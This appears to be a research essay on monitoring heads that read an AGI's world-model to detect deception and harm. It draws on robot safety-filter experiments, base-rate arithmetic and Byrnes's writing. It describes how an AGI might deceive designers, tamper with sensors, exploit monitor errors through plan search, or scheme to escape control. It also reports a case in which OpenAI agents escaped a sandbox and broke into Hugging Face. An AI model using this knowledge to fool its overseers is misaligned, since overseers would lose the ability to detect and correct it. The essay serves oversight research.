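For the AGI that wants to delete the backup, the penalty could be calculated over three goals: recovering the first test's data, storing a large video, and emailing the designers. Their values might be 0.9, 0.3 and 1.0 if the AGI does nothing, and 0, 0.5 and 1.0 if it deletes the last copy of the log. The penalty is then 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. If the original log still exists, the first value might fall only to 0.85, giving a penalty of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. The penalty includes the loss of the option to recover the data even if nobody needs the log today.

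The 0.2 comes from the extra disk space, which is an improvement. Penalising gains as well as losses discourages an agent from acquiring power, but a head for irreversible harm should probably count only losses. An earlier measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for reducing its ability to reach desirable states, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

Designers don't have a list of harms, but they may not need one to choose the goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple environments, random goals were enough for agents to avoid side effects while still earning their main reward, though nobody had specified what counts as a side effect. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, this works because an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect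 on the true objective too. That paper generalises the method to other scoring functions and adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

Random goals are less likely to be enough in a large world, where hardly any of them would involve one patient's privacy. The measure can also miss harm if it counts only the AGI's options, since publishing the diagnosis may leave the AGI able to do everything it could do before while the patient loses a job. Designers could define goals from the patient's point of view, but they would first have to decide whose options matter.

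Some of this judgement can wait until the system is in use. *AnySafe* (2025) lets people show a robot an image of the outcome it should avoid, and change the image at run time. This method suits spills and collisions better than breaches of confidence, which have no characteristic appearance.

### Predicting failure from a learned world-model

Robots already have predictors that read a learned world-model and forecast a failure that people have defined. As part of its SQRL method, *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trained an early version, called a safety critic, to estimate the probability of future failure from the current state and action. The critic learns by a variant of the temporal-difference rule in which the forecast ends at the first failure. *SafeDreamer* (2023) used futures generated by a world-model to train a critic for costs alongside the usual one for rewards.

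A safety critic forecasts what will happen if the agent keeps following a particular policy. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, instead calculate whether any course of action could still prevent the failure. They first train a classifier ℓ(z) on labelled images, so that it is negative when the latent state z shows a failure that has already happened. They then train a second network to approximate

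V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state the world-model predicts after an action, and the maximum is over all available actions. If V is negative, the robot has failed or is bound to fail whatever it does. In one simulated run, V turned negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

The task in that simulation was to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Nakamura and colleagues used the predictors as filters, which take over from the robot's usual policy when the forecast is bad. They tested each version from the same 50 starting positions, and both kinds of filter used the same world-model and failure classifier:

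| | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The last two rows differ by only one accident in 50 runs. The clear advantage of the reachability filter is that the robot could still do its job.

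They also had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles, using a deliberately bad policy learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. In one of those cases it reacted before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The researchers note that a filter can protect only against outcomes that its world-model can predict, so the training data has to include some unsafe behaviour. Theirs included 150 demonstrations with spills.

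Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tried to make these filters more robust to errors in the world-model. At each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the cameras. It considers a wider range of possible states when recent errors are larger, and uses the worst value of V in that range. In one run of a simulated task where a robot arm puts a globe on a shelf next to a vase, the original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Their filter intervened earlier, and the vase stayed up.

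They then compared four methods over 480 runs in which a real robot arm replayed recorded motions to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world-model received outdated camera images, their method rescued twice as many of the failing runs as the best competing filter. Their method has no formal safety guarantee, and it can respond to a wrong prediction only after observing an error.

### Hazards that the world-model leaves out

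A head can't warn about something its inputs don't represent. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball that rolls through a maze. They put a block in a random place, where the camera could see it but the ball's position and speed sensors could not. They set each filter's threshold so that it should miss about 2% of all hazards, including collisions with the walls. The last column below covers 109 episodes in which the ball could reach its goal:

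| What the filter reads | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model trained without safety labels | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World-model trained partly on safety labels | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but two of them performed badly on the block. To check the cause, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter treated both scenes alike in every pair, while the third distinguished them in 86% of pairs.

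The first design corresponds to a monitoring head behind a stop-gradient. In the second, errors in predicting safety also train the world-model, but this helped only slightly. These results come from one maze and one world-model, so the extra training might help more in another system. The separate encoder worked best, but it judged only one short action at a time. To judge an AGI's plan to delete a backup next week, a head would also need to read the world-model, because the plan exists only there.

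Mootz and colleagues' threshold also comes with a statistical guarantee, provided future hazards resemble the examples used to set it. To guarantee a miss rate of at most δ, designers need at least 1/δ − 1 examples of hazards, which is 49 for a 2% miss rate and 999 for 0.1%. They cannot collect these examples if the hazard is a disaster that nobody has seen.

### From robots to people and institutions

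In the robot experiments, the models had many failures to learn from. Hazards made up 16.8% of the recorded actions in the maze, and Cao and Bansal's data for the vase task contained 1,286 failures in 3,000 runs. The failures were also visible within seconds, and the researchers had defined failure in advance. These studies are good evidence that a learned world-model can support early warnings of familiar physical accidents, but much weaker evidence about financial, social or political harm.

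Some social harms leave records, so designers could train a head on accounts of past bank failures and leaks. The first-person problem would matter less here than it does for deception, because a leak can ruin a patient's career whoever caused it. But the records cover only harms that somebody noticed. They also come from a world without AGIs, and people may respond differently to a rumour once software can produce a thousand versions of it in a minute.

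Reversibility is also harder to test, because undoing an action depends on other people. A company can buy back shares it has sold if the new owners will sell. If an AGI sells shares in small amounts, each sale may be easy to reverse, but together they could start a panic that bankrupts the company. A head that evaluated each sale separately would miss this risk. Political changes may be legally reversible and still last for decades, because those who benefit from a new law will defend it.

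### Sensors that the AGI can alter

Even a well-understood harm has to be detected before the head can learn to predict it. Designers may point a camera at the vase and use its signal as ground truth, but the AGI could break the vase and feed the camera an old picture. As with harm that overseers miss, the head would learn to expect no harm from such plans. If two plans did the same damage, the one that also disabled the camera would look safer. This could happen even without any intent to deceive, since the AGI might have moved the camera only because it was in the way.

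Researchers call this measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) created datasets for it and found simple detection techniques that beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. It adds that datasets closer to real-world tampering are still needed.

Designers can make tampering harder by using several kinds of sensor and keeping some of them out of the AGI's reach. A pressure pad under the vase would contradict a camera that had been tampered with. Designers could also alter the sensors themselves in staged tests and label those cases by what really happened, as with the replaced log entries. For social harm, though, the sensors are often people, such as customers who complain or journalists who investigate. An AGI that talks to them can affect what they report, and designers can't put them out of its reach.

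## Why a head's readings can become unreliable

A head's readings can be wrong even if every label is correct, because the labels cover only some of the AGI's thoughts and the AGI keeps having new ones. This is true even if nobody can tamper with the evidence and the head is silent and sits behind a stop-gradient, so that its readings don't affect the AGI.

### Plans that the AGI drops

The AGI considers far more plans than it carries out. If it thinks of reporting only the second test result and then drops the idea, there is no report for an overseer to object to or an auditor to check, so a head that learns from outcomes gets no label for that thought.

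The AGI's preferences affect which outcomes are missing from a head's training data. Suppose the AGI considers deleting a file 100 times in a month, and in ten of those cases the file is the last copy. It currently dislikes losing data, so it drops those ten plans and carries out the other 90, which do no harm. A head for irreversible harm then has 90 examples of harmless deletion and none of harmful deletion. Lenders have a similar problem, because they don't find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. If the AGI later stops caring about lost data, it will carry out plans that delete last copies, and the head will have no training examples of them.

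The temporal-difference rule can make this worse, because it pulls the forecast for a dropped plan towards the forecast for whatever the AGI thinks about next. Suppose the head correctly gives a deceptive plan 0.8 and the harmless thought that follows 0.02. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and no labelling errors, one update lowers the plan's reading to 0.72, and ten such episodes lower it to 0.29.

Designers could prevent this by skipping the update whenever the AGI drops a plan. Byrnes thinks human compassion works in a similar way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he suggests that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which innate circuits for faces, voices and touch correct when somebody is there. When nobody is, the detector stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers his spouse a small bubble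 tea if he agrees to vaporise a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though he would never see the aliens and nobody would find out. On his account, not seeing a victim doesn't teach people that harming unseen victims is fine, because the detector isn't learning at the time.

Skipping updates preserves what the head has learned, including its mistakes. The AGI may understand what a dropped plan would have led to, but that knowledge doesn't automatically reach the head. As a human example, Byrnes says he has never taken cocaine and feels mostly neutral about the idea of taking it, even though he knows it would cause intense feelings. He infers that Thought Assessors learn strongly from experience and only weakly from reading.

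An AGI might also avoid some situations on purpose. Byrnes doesn't smoke because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". He is interested in how an AGI could protect its desires from change this way, but a head would also get no experience of the avoided situations to learn from. People could fill some of the gaps by judging dropped plans on their merits, if they could reliably find out what those plans were.

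### The first cue that works

Even where labels exist, the head may learn the wrong thing from them. Byrnes uses the term "finders keepers" for a head's tendency to keep the first cue that predicts well, and he relates it to blocking, an effect in animal psychology. If a rat has learned that a tone comes before a shock, and a light then starts to appear with the tone, the rat learns little about the light.

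A very simple head shows how this happens. Let its output be

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the job is in the folder that the testers use, and x₂ is 1 if the designers will end up believing something false. After each example, the algorithm adds α × error to the weight of every active variable. Suppose the designers put all their staged lies in that folder and no honest jobs, and early in training the world-model has no variable like x₂. With α = 0.5, five examples raise w₁ from 0 to 0.97.

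The world-model then acquires x₂. On the next staged lie, both variables are active, but the remaining error is only 0.03, and the algorithm splits it equally between them. The head now fits its training examples perfectly with w₂ at about 0.016. When the AGI plans to deceive its designers outside the test folder, the reading is about 0.016. If both variables had been available from the start, each weight would have reached 0.5.

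Training on honest jobs in the test folder would bring the error back and eventually move the weight to x₂. Designers can add such examples for any coincidence they notice, but a large world-model contains many variables that might coincide with deception in the training data.

A correct label can also strengthen the wrong concept if the AGI misunderstands what happened. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised in January 2026), Byrnes imagines that Tessa punches him in the stomach and he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. Afterwards he feels nervous around Jessa, because his brain associated the real pain with the person he thought had caused it.

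Some AI safety researchers hope that the concept designers want will be simpler than the alternatives, so that a learning algorithm finds it first. Byrnes doubts this for honesty, arguing in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that "don't be misleading" is not obviously simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He is fairly sure the AGI would learn the second one first, because getting caught leads directly to an annoyed person. Training data could distinguish the two if it included uncaught lies that were correctly labeled.

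### Freezing the head or continuing to train it

Designers could train the head thoroughly, test it, and then freeze it. But Byrnes considers freezing the world-model out of the question, because an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. A frozen head would therefore keep the same connections to a network that is changing.

Suppose a linear head responds to a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents "the designers will believe something false". If further learning rotates that pattern by 60 degrees without changing its strength, the head's reading falls by half. At 90 degrees, the reading is zero. The AGI may still be having the same thought, but in its logs it would appear to have become more honest.

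An ontological crisis is a more sudden change, in which part of an agent's world-model has to be rebuilt on a new foundation, as when a religious person who wants to get into heaven stops believing that heaven exists. Byrnes describes an AGI that at first regards its supervisor as a single rational agent, so "what the supervisor wants" is well defined. It later learns that people's wishes are contradictory and depend on context. A head attached to the old concept might stop responding because the AGI no longer thinks in those terms. Designers would not know when to expect this. In another of his examples, an AGI works helpfully for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and comes to value human lives no more than rocks.

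An AGI has some reason to keep the concepts it cares about stable. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that someone who loves the moon would not respond to a threat against it by convincing himself that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. But the AGI has no such reason to preserve a concept that only a silent head uses.

The alternative is to keep training the head so that it follows these changes. That requires trustworthy labels after deployment, when the AGI is doing real work rather than staged tests. If ten thoughts in a million are deceptive, reviewers who pick thoughts at random will have to check about five million to find 50 examples. At a minute each, that is roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. Labels from ordinary overseers would be easier to get, but the head would learn to miss the same things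 those overseers miss.

Byrnes describes a similar dilemma for the AGI's desires. If the reward signal keeps updating them, they fit it more and more closely, and the AGI learns to exploit the signal's mistakes, which he calls over-sculpting. If the updates stop, the desires depend on concepts that keep shifting, which he calls under-sculpting. He offers no solution, but he thinks that switching off all updates at a fixed time is too crude, and that designers should look for ways to block only certain updates in certain situations.

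The dilemma is milder for a silent head, because its mistakes don't become the AGI's motives. Designers could freeze the head most of the time and periodically present the AGI with a set of situations whose labels they trust. They would need to replay the situations rather than recordings of old neural activity, because the recordings come from an earlier world-model. If the head's readings had changed, the designers could retrain it on the same set. Presenting thousands of situations would interrupt the AGI's work and create the competitive disadvantage that Byrnes describes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. The replays would also test only whether the head still recognises old kinds of deception.

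### New plans and inner alignment

Byrnes considers a very powerful AGI that makes a plan, and a head that indicates the plan almost certainly won't violate human norms. He says whether people can trust this reading is essentially the question of inner alignment.

An AGI is inner-aligned, in his sense, if its valence guess for a plan reflects the reward that carrying out the plan would actually bring. Outer alignment concerns whether the code that sets the reward matches what the designers intended. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced both terms for a different setup, so other writers may mean something slightly different by them.

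The definition of inner alignment also describes a reliable disapproval head if "reward" is replaced with "the overseer's objection". In both cases, a predictor that learned from past signals has to be right about a thought unlike any it learned from. Many predictors would fit the same past signals but disagree about the new thought. If only 20 yes-or-no features of a plan mattered, there would be just over a million combinations, and 10,000 labelled plans would cover less than 1% of them. For the rest, the head's reading would depend on which similarities between plans the learning algorithm favours.

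Byrnes expects this to matter most for the plans that make an AGI useful. Intelligence consists largely of having new ideas, and he says a predictor can only match parts of a new idea to old thoughts. For instance, a plan to invent a technology may resemble past engineering projects in most respects but have social effects that none of them had.

People may underestimate this problem. Byrnes says that when people ask whether a strange future would count as "human flourishing", they consult their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to extend naturally to the new case. A head has only the associations it has learned. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* replied that the language model Claude Opus already reasons in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. In the post, Byrnes argues that such tests are often less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet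 is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He compares a truly unfamiliar case to the modern world as an ancient Egyptian would see it. Byrnes and the commenter disagree partly about where moral judgement comes from. The commenter thinks people learn much of it from culture, which would make it easier for a predictor trained on human writing to acquire.

A monitoring head's task may be easier than full inner alignment. A head for "this plan changes the AGI's own code" predicts one narrow property of a plan, whereas valence has to sum up everything good and bad about it. The AGI also searches for plans with a high valence, so it is likely to find the valence guess's mistakes, while nothing searches for mistakes in a silent head. And Byrnes doesn't want the valence guess to be perfectly accurate, because an AGI that correctly predicted the reward from hacking its own reward signal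 would find that plan very appealing. Making a silent head more accurate has no such drawback. But a silent head uses the same world-model as the valence assessor, and if designers train both on similar situations, they may well fail on the same new plans.

A reader of Byrnes's proposal objected that if an AGI grows more intelligent after deployment, its designers won't be able to tell whether a Thought Assessor generalises wrongly. Designers usually test a predictor on examples kept out of its training, but they can do this only for plans they can think of, which excludes the ones the reader was worried about. Byrnes agreed and referred the reader to his ideas about detecting when an AGI is in an unfamiliar situation.

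### Warning signs of an unfamiliar plan

Byrnes is "cautiously optimistic" that a simple algorithm could detect an edge case, a situation where the AGI's learned concepts and preferences break down. He thinks it would be much harder to understand what the edge case is about. He suggests four possible signs: a head predicts an unusually wide range of outcomes, heads diverge in new ways, the AGI's reaction to a plan flips between good and bad, or its world-model settles into a state to which it assigns a very low probability.

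A head may predict a wide range of outcomes because the result depends on chance, as with a coin toss. To check, designers could train several copies of the head from different random starting points. If all the copies predict an even chance of an objection, the outcome probably does depend on chance. If some predict a probability of 0.1 and others 0.9, the training data didn't determine the answer.

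A narrow range is less informative, because a head can become more confident as a plan becomes stranger. Many classifiers turn a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose ordinary harmless thoughts score around −2, which gives a reading of 0.12. A peculiar plan that activates the same features five times as strongly would score −10, giving a reading of about 0.00005. The formula doesn't account for how far the plan is from the training examples.

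Copies of a head can also agree on a wrong answer if they all learned the same coincidental cue or all read a world-model that omits the danger. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, for example, the filter that read an ordinary world-model met its overall target but often missed the block. More copies of that filter would probably have made the same mistake.

Divergence between heads could expose some of these errors. If a plan scores well for helpfulness but badly for "an ethical person might do this", and those scores have always moved together before, the plan is probably worth checking. Six safety heads form only 15 pairs to compare, but 30,000 dictionary heads form about 450 million. If each of those pairs had a one-in-a-million chance of diverging on any given thought, about 450 would diverge per thought. Useful inventions would also produce unusual combinations of readings.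 Comparing heads can't expose a mistake that all of them share, which might happen if the same annotators labelled the same videos for every head.

Byrnes interprets a flipping valence as the AGI "feeling torn" while it attends to different aspects of one plan. Elsewhere he mentions helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist lose their faith, which fits some parts of the idea of being helpful and conflicts with others. Valence might well flip in that case, but it might also flip over a difficult but ordinary trade-off, such as cost against speed. An AGI that had no reservations about deceiving its designers would show no conflict.

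An improbable world-model state would indicate that the AGI is confused, which is a useful warning when the AGI first encounters something new. But the world-model can learn about new things just by observing them, whereas the head needs labels. After a month with a new technology, the AGI may find it unremarkable even though the head has had no training on it, so the warning can disappear before the head becomes reliable.

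Prediction errors in the world-model are a related sign, and Cao and Bansal's robot filter used them with some success. But successful deception may produce no such errors. If the AGI reports only the second test result, and the designers approve the project because they believe the system is safe, everything happens as the AGI's world-model predicted.

### Ten deceptive thoughts in a million

A head can be accurate by ordinary standards and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an AGI has a million thoughts, which takes about 28 hours at ten a second, and ten of them are deceptive. The head detects 99% of deceptive thoughts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

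- True alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each takes five minutes to review, the reviewers need more than 830 hours for every 28 hours that the AGI runs. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the fraction of thoughts that are deceptive. Because b is so small here, raising d from 99% to 100% would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.001%. By the rule of three, designers would need around 300,000 harmless thoughts without a single false alarm to be 95% confident of a rate that low.

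Combining readings could greatly reduce false alarms. A deceptive plan probably takes several thoughts in a row, so designers could divide the AGI's thoughts into blocks of ten and raise an alarm only when a block has at least three flags. If false flags occurred independently, a harmless block would have about a 0.01% chance of reaching three, and a million thoughts would produce about 11 false alarms instead of 10,000. Ten deceptive thoughts in a row would still almost certainly trigger an alarm.

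In practice, both kinds of error are likely to be correlated across thoughts. If the AGI spends an hour checking invoices for fraud, a head that also responds to other people's deception could flag hundreds of thoughts in a row. The 99% detection rate is an average over the deceptive plans in the designers' tests, but all ten thoughts in this example may belong to one new plan. If the head doesn't recognise that plan, it could miss all ten.

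## Whether a head's output should influence the agent

Suppose a deception head gives a high reading while the AGI considers sending its designers only the second test result. The designers must have decided beforehand how their software will respond. It could record the reading, call a person, reject the plan, or make this kind of plan less attractive to the AGI. A head may be accurate enough for logging but not for shaping what the AGI wants.

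### Four uses of a reading

| Use | What the agent learns | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | Nothing directly | A misleading log entry | Nobody looks at the plan until it causes trouble |
| Alarm that calls a person | Which plans lead to interruptions | A reviewer's time and perhaps a stopped job | The plan goes ahead |
| Threshold that rejects plans | Which plans get through | A good plan is lost | The plan goes ahead, and people may assume it is safe |
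| Term in the reward | Which kinds of thought have high valence | The AGI comes to avoid something useful | The AGI comes to favour something harmful |

Silent logging interferes least with the agent and also protects people least. The AGI could finish a short plan before anyone opened the log.

An alarm is faster, and OpenAI already runs an alarm system on its language models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first layer is a set of probes that read a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI tested the system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company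 that hosts AI models. In this test, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI built these safeguards after the incident, so the replay is weaker evidence than a new case would be. A new case came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results are for the whole chain, and the probes might do much worse alone.

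False alarms can disrupt an agent's work even if nobody uses them to train it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The head that raised 10,000 false alarms in a million thoughts would trigger this rule about once every ten seconds.

In a brain-like AGI, the Steering Subsystem could enforce a threshold on the head's output without human involvement, by overriding the valence guess with a negative value so that the Thought Generator drops the plan. But the valence assessor learns from overrides, so similar plans become less attractive even before the head responds to them. Designers could avoid this by leaving valence alone and blocking the action before it leaves the computer. The AGI would still learn that such plans fail, much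 as the Atari agents kept learning while the Blocker restricted them.

A reward term uses the head's reading to raise or lower the valence by degrees. One wrong reading can then affect many later plans, because learned valence carries over to similar thoughts. For example, if the head mistakes a fair summary for a deceptive one, an external block stops only that summary, but a reward term might make the AGI reluctant to summarise anything.

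### Combining several scores

In Byrnes's proposal, the safety and task heads together determine how good a plan is overall. He thinks adding up their scores is probably a bad idea, because a plan could score catastrophically on one safety head and make up for it with high scores on other heads. He would prefer a function with strongly diminishing returns, perhaps with a minimum acceptable score on each head, though he says he doesn't know much about the details.

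Suppose the AGI compares two plans. Plan A is to report both test results and repair the fault, and plan B is to report only the second result:

| | Honesty | Avoiding harm | Task | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.405 |
| Plan B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.18 |

Addition picks plan B. A minimum of 0.5 on each safety score rejects it, however well it does on the task.

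Diminishing returns help only if they are steep enough. If the designers add the square roots of the scores, plan B still wins, by 2.68 to 2.60. Multiplying the scores has a stronger effect, and plan A wins. But plan B would have the higher product if its task score rose above 4.5, so a plan that involves lying can still win if its task score is high enough.

The minimum has a different weakness, because the AGI will often prefer plans just above it, where a small error by the head decides whether they pass. For example, a plan C that scores 0.51 for honesty, 0.9 for avoiding harm and 2.0 for the task passes, and it beats plan A whether the designers then add the scores or multiply them. If plan C's honesty score should have been 0.45, an error of 0.06 was enough to let it through.

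Raising the minimum would reject more plans like C, along with more good ones. The share of good plans rejected also grows with the number of heads. If each of six safety heads wrongly rejects 5% of good plans, and their mistakes are independent, the AGI loses about 26% of its good plans. With 20 such heads, it loses about 64%.

### Rejecting plans that are uncertain

A plan can score well but be too unfamiliar for anyone to trust the scores. Byrnes's simplest rule for this case is "when in doubt, just don't do it". If the software that detects edge cases flags a thought, it forces the thought's valence negative, and the AGI drops the plan.

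The obvious risk is paralysis, where every plan seems too uncertain and the AGI does nothing. Byrnes doesn't consider this dangerous in itself, unless the AGI is in charge of something like a burning aeroplane. An AGI that sometimes gets stuck could still invent technologies or help design a safer successor. He worries more about an AGI that is always stuck, because its programmers would probably relax the rule until it became useful, and the remaining caution might then be too little to keep people safe.

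Even an occasional rejection can stop a long project. If a project has 20 unfamiliar steps and each has a 10% chance of triggering the rule, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The AGI could look for another route, but the rule would favour familiar ones, and people want an AGI partly for its new ideas. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes raises the same objection to penalising an agent for entering situations unlike its training.

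Byrnes would rather have an AGI that gathers information to reduce its uncertainty and stays cautious about whatever remains. One possibility is to pause the AGI at each edge case so that programmers can work out what it is thinking and set the valence themselves. Programmers can look at a picture that an image classifier labels with low confidence, but an AGI's thought may be much harder to interpret, and Byrnes doubts that the tools for doing so will be good enough.

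Another possibility is to give the AGI a desire to ask for clarification. It could then use its full intelligence to explain the problem and learn when its supervisor wants to hear from it. But this desire would depend on learned concepts too, and they could fail in a strange situation. For example, the AGI would have to judge whether an answer counts if the supervisor is drunk or the question was leading. A rule outside the AGI's motivation is cruder, but it would still apply if that motivation went wrong.

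### Search favours underestimated risks

Using a head to choose between plans makes its readings less reliable for the plans the AGI chooses. This would happen even if the head were right on average and the AGI had no wish to deceive anyone.

Suppose the AGI considers 1,000 plans that are all equally risky. The head's reading for plan i is

rᵢ = R + eᵢ

where R is the true risk and eᵢ is the head's error. If the AGI picks the plan with the lowest reading, it picks the one whose risk the head underestimates most. With independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of 1,000 readings is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too low. If the true risk is 50 on some scale and the standard deviation of the errors is 10, the chosen plan has a reading of about 18.

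The error grows slowly with the number of plans considered. It averages about 1.5 standard deviations for ten plans, 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million. At ten thoughts a second, an AGI could consider 1,000 plans in under two minutes.

A threshold doesn't prevent this. If designers reject every plan with a reading above 25, about six of the 1,000 plans will still pass, and the true risk of each is still 50. If the AGI chose its plan for reasons unrelated to the head's errors, as it might with a silent head, the reading for the chosen plan would average 50, and the designers would see the danger.

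In practice some plans are safer than others, so choosing plans with low readings does some good. Suppose true risks also vary around 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If the AGI picks the plan with the lowest of 1,000 readings, that reading will be about 4, and the plan's true risk will be about 27 on average. The plan is much safer than most, but much more dangerous than its reading indicates. This may be acceptable if the designers allow for the difference, but to do that they would need to know how large the head's errors are and how many plans the AGI considered.

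The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the head underestimated every plan by the same amount, searching longer wouldn't make the error worse. But if it made a few very large errors, which are almost impossible under a normal distribution, a long search could do far more damage than calculated here.

Training on the readings adds a further pressure because it changes which plans the agent thinks of. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes a warning from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". He thinks developers should train only on a model's final output and use their tools for reading its internal activity to detect misbehavior. A reply to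 *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a 2026 forum question, adds that the pressure moves into the parts of a model that people don't know about or don't fully understand.

### Rewards based only on behaviour

Training on outputs alone uses what Byrnes calls a "behaviorist" reward, which depends only on an agent's outward actions and the state of the world. Almost all rewards in published research are of this kind, including points for winning a game and scores from a model trained on people's ratings. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that such a reward doesn't punish the lies people miss, so it supports "follow the rules" less consistently than "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". He expects an AGI to learn the second.

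Byrnes thinks this would eventually lead to scheming, where the AGI pretends to cooperate while looking for ways to escape control. A copy of the AGI on the internet could earn money, buy computing power or pressure its designers, which would help with almost any goal the AGI had acquired. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since learning algorithms don't always find the strategy with the highest reward.

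One reply is that designers could tempt the AGI with staged opportunities to misbehave and punish it whenever it took them. Byrnes compares such an AGI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later left the front door open and no guards alive, nobody would expect him to wait for the police. His punishments taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants to get out. Similarly, an AGI that falls for a staged opportunity would get better at recognising them. Byrnes thinks designers should definitely use these tests, but as a check on the AGI rather than the main way of making it trustworthy.

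He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that AI assistants could help people catch more misbehaviour as the AGI improves. He accepts that this might keep the AGI under control, but argues that the assistants would still miss some misbehaviour, and the AGI would still learn that it benefits from undetected violations.

Today's language models are an apparent counterexample, because developers have trained them on people's ratings without making them scheme in secret. Byrnes answers that most of their abilities come from learning to predict text, and that training on ratings mainly changes how they respond. He expects a brain-like AGI to get its abilities from reinforcement learning with foresight, so flaws in its reward would matter far more. This is a prediction about a system nobody has built, and he offers no experiment to support it.

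Byrnes's main evidence that another kind of reward is possible is that people can feel distressed about a friend who is suffering far away, even though nothing about the friend reaches their senses. He infers that innate reward circuits respond to activity in the learned world-model, which would mean that the brain already uses readings of thoughts in its reward. An AGI's reward could likewise include a head for "the designers will believe something false". The AGI would then be penalized for thinking of sending only the second result, even if nobody would ever find the first.

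A reward based on thoughts isn't necessarily safe. Curiosity is one such reward, and Byrnes thinks it makes an AGI harder to align. He also accepts that his argument about getting caught applies to at least some of these rewards. An imperfect head would miss some deceptive plans, just as an overseer misses some deceptive actions.

### Separate learning for beliefs and desires

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he says that training them on readings of their internal activity is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless those readings someday become thorough enough to catch every bad thought. He thinks brain-like AGI may be different because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately.

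His toy model treats desire as a weighted sum of beliefs:

valence = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x shows how active one feature of the world-model is, and each w is a learned weight. Suppose x₁ stands for "the designers will believe something false", and the deception head reads it. When the AGI considers the misleading report, the head's output lowers the reward, and the learning algorithm makes w₁ more negative, so the AGI comes to dislike such plans. But x₁ belongs to the world-model, which learns from whether its predictions come true. The lower reward doesn't directly change x₁ (in Byrnes's phrase, "the loop doesn't close"), so the head can go on reading it.

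In a footnote added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes calls this a bit oversimplified. If the AGI happens to think of a deceptive plan that the head misses, that plan earns more reward than one the head catches, so the AGI will return to it more often. A plan that is only partly of this kind might also earn some extra reward and gradually lead the AGI to one that fully is. Byrnes still thinks his design is much less obviously doomed than the language-model version, because the reward can't directly create such a plan if the world-model doesn't already contain it.

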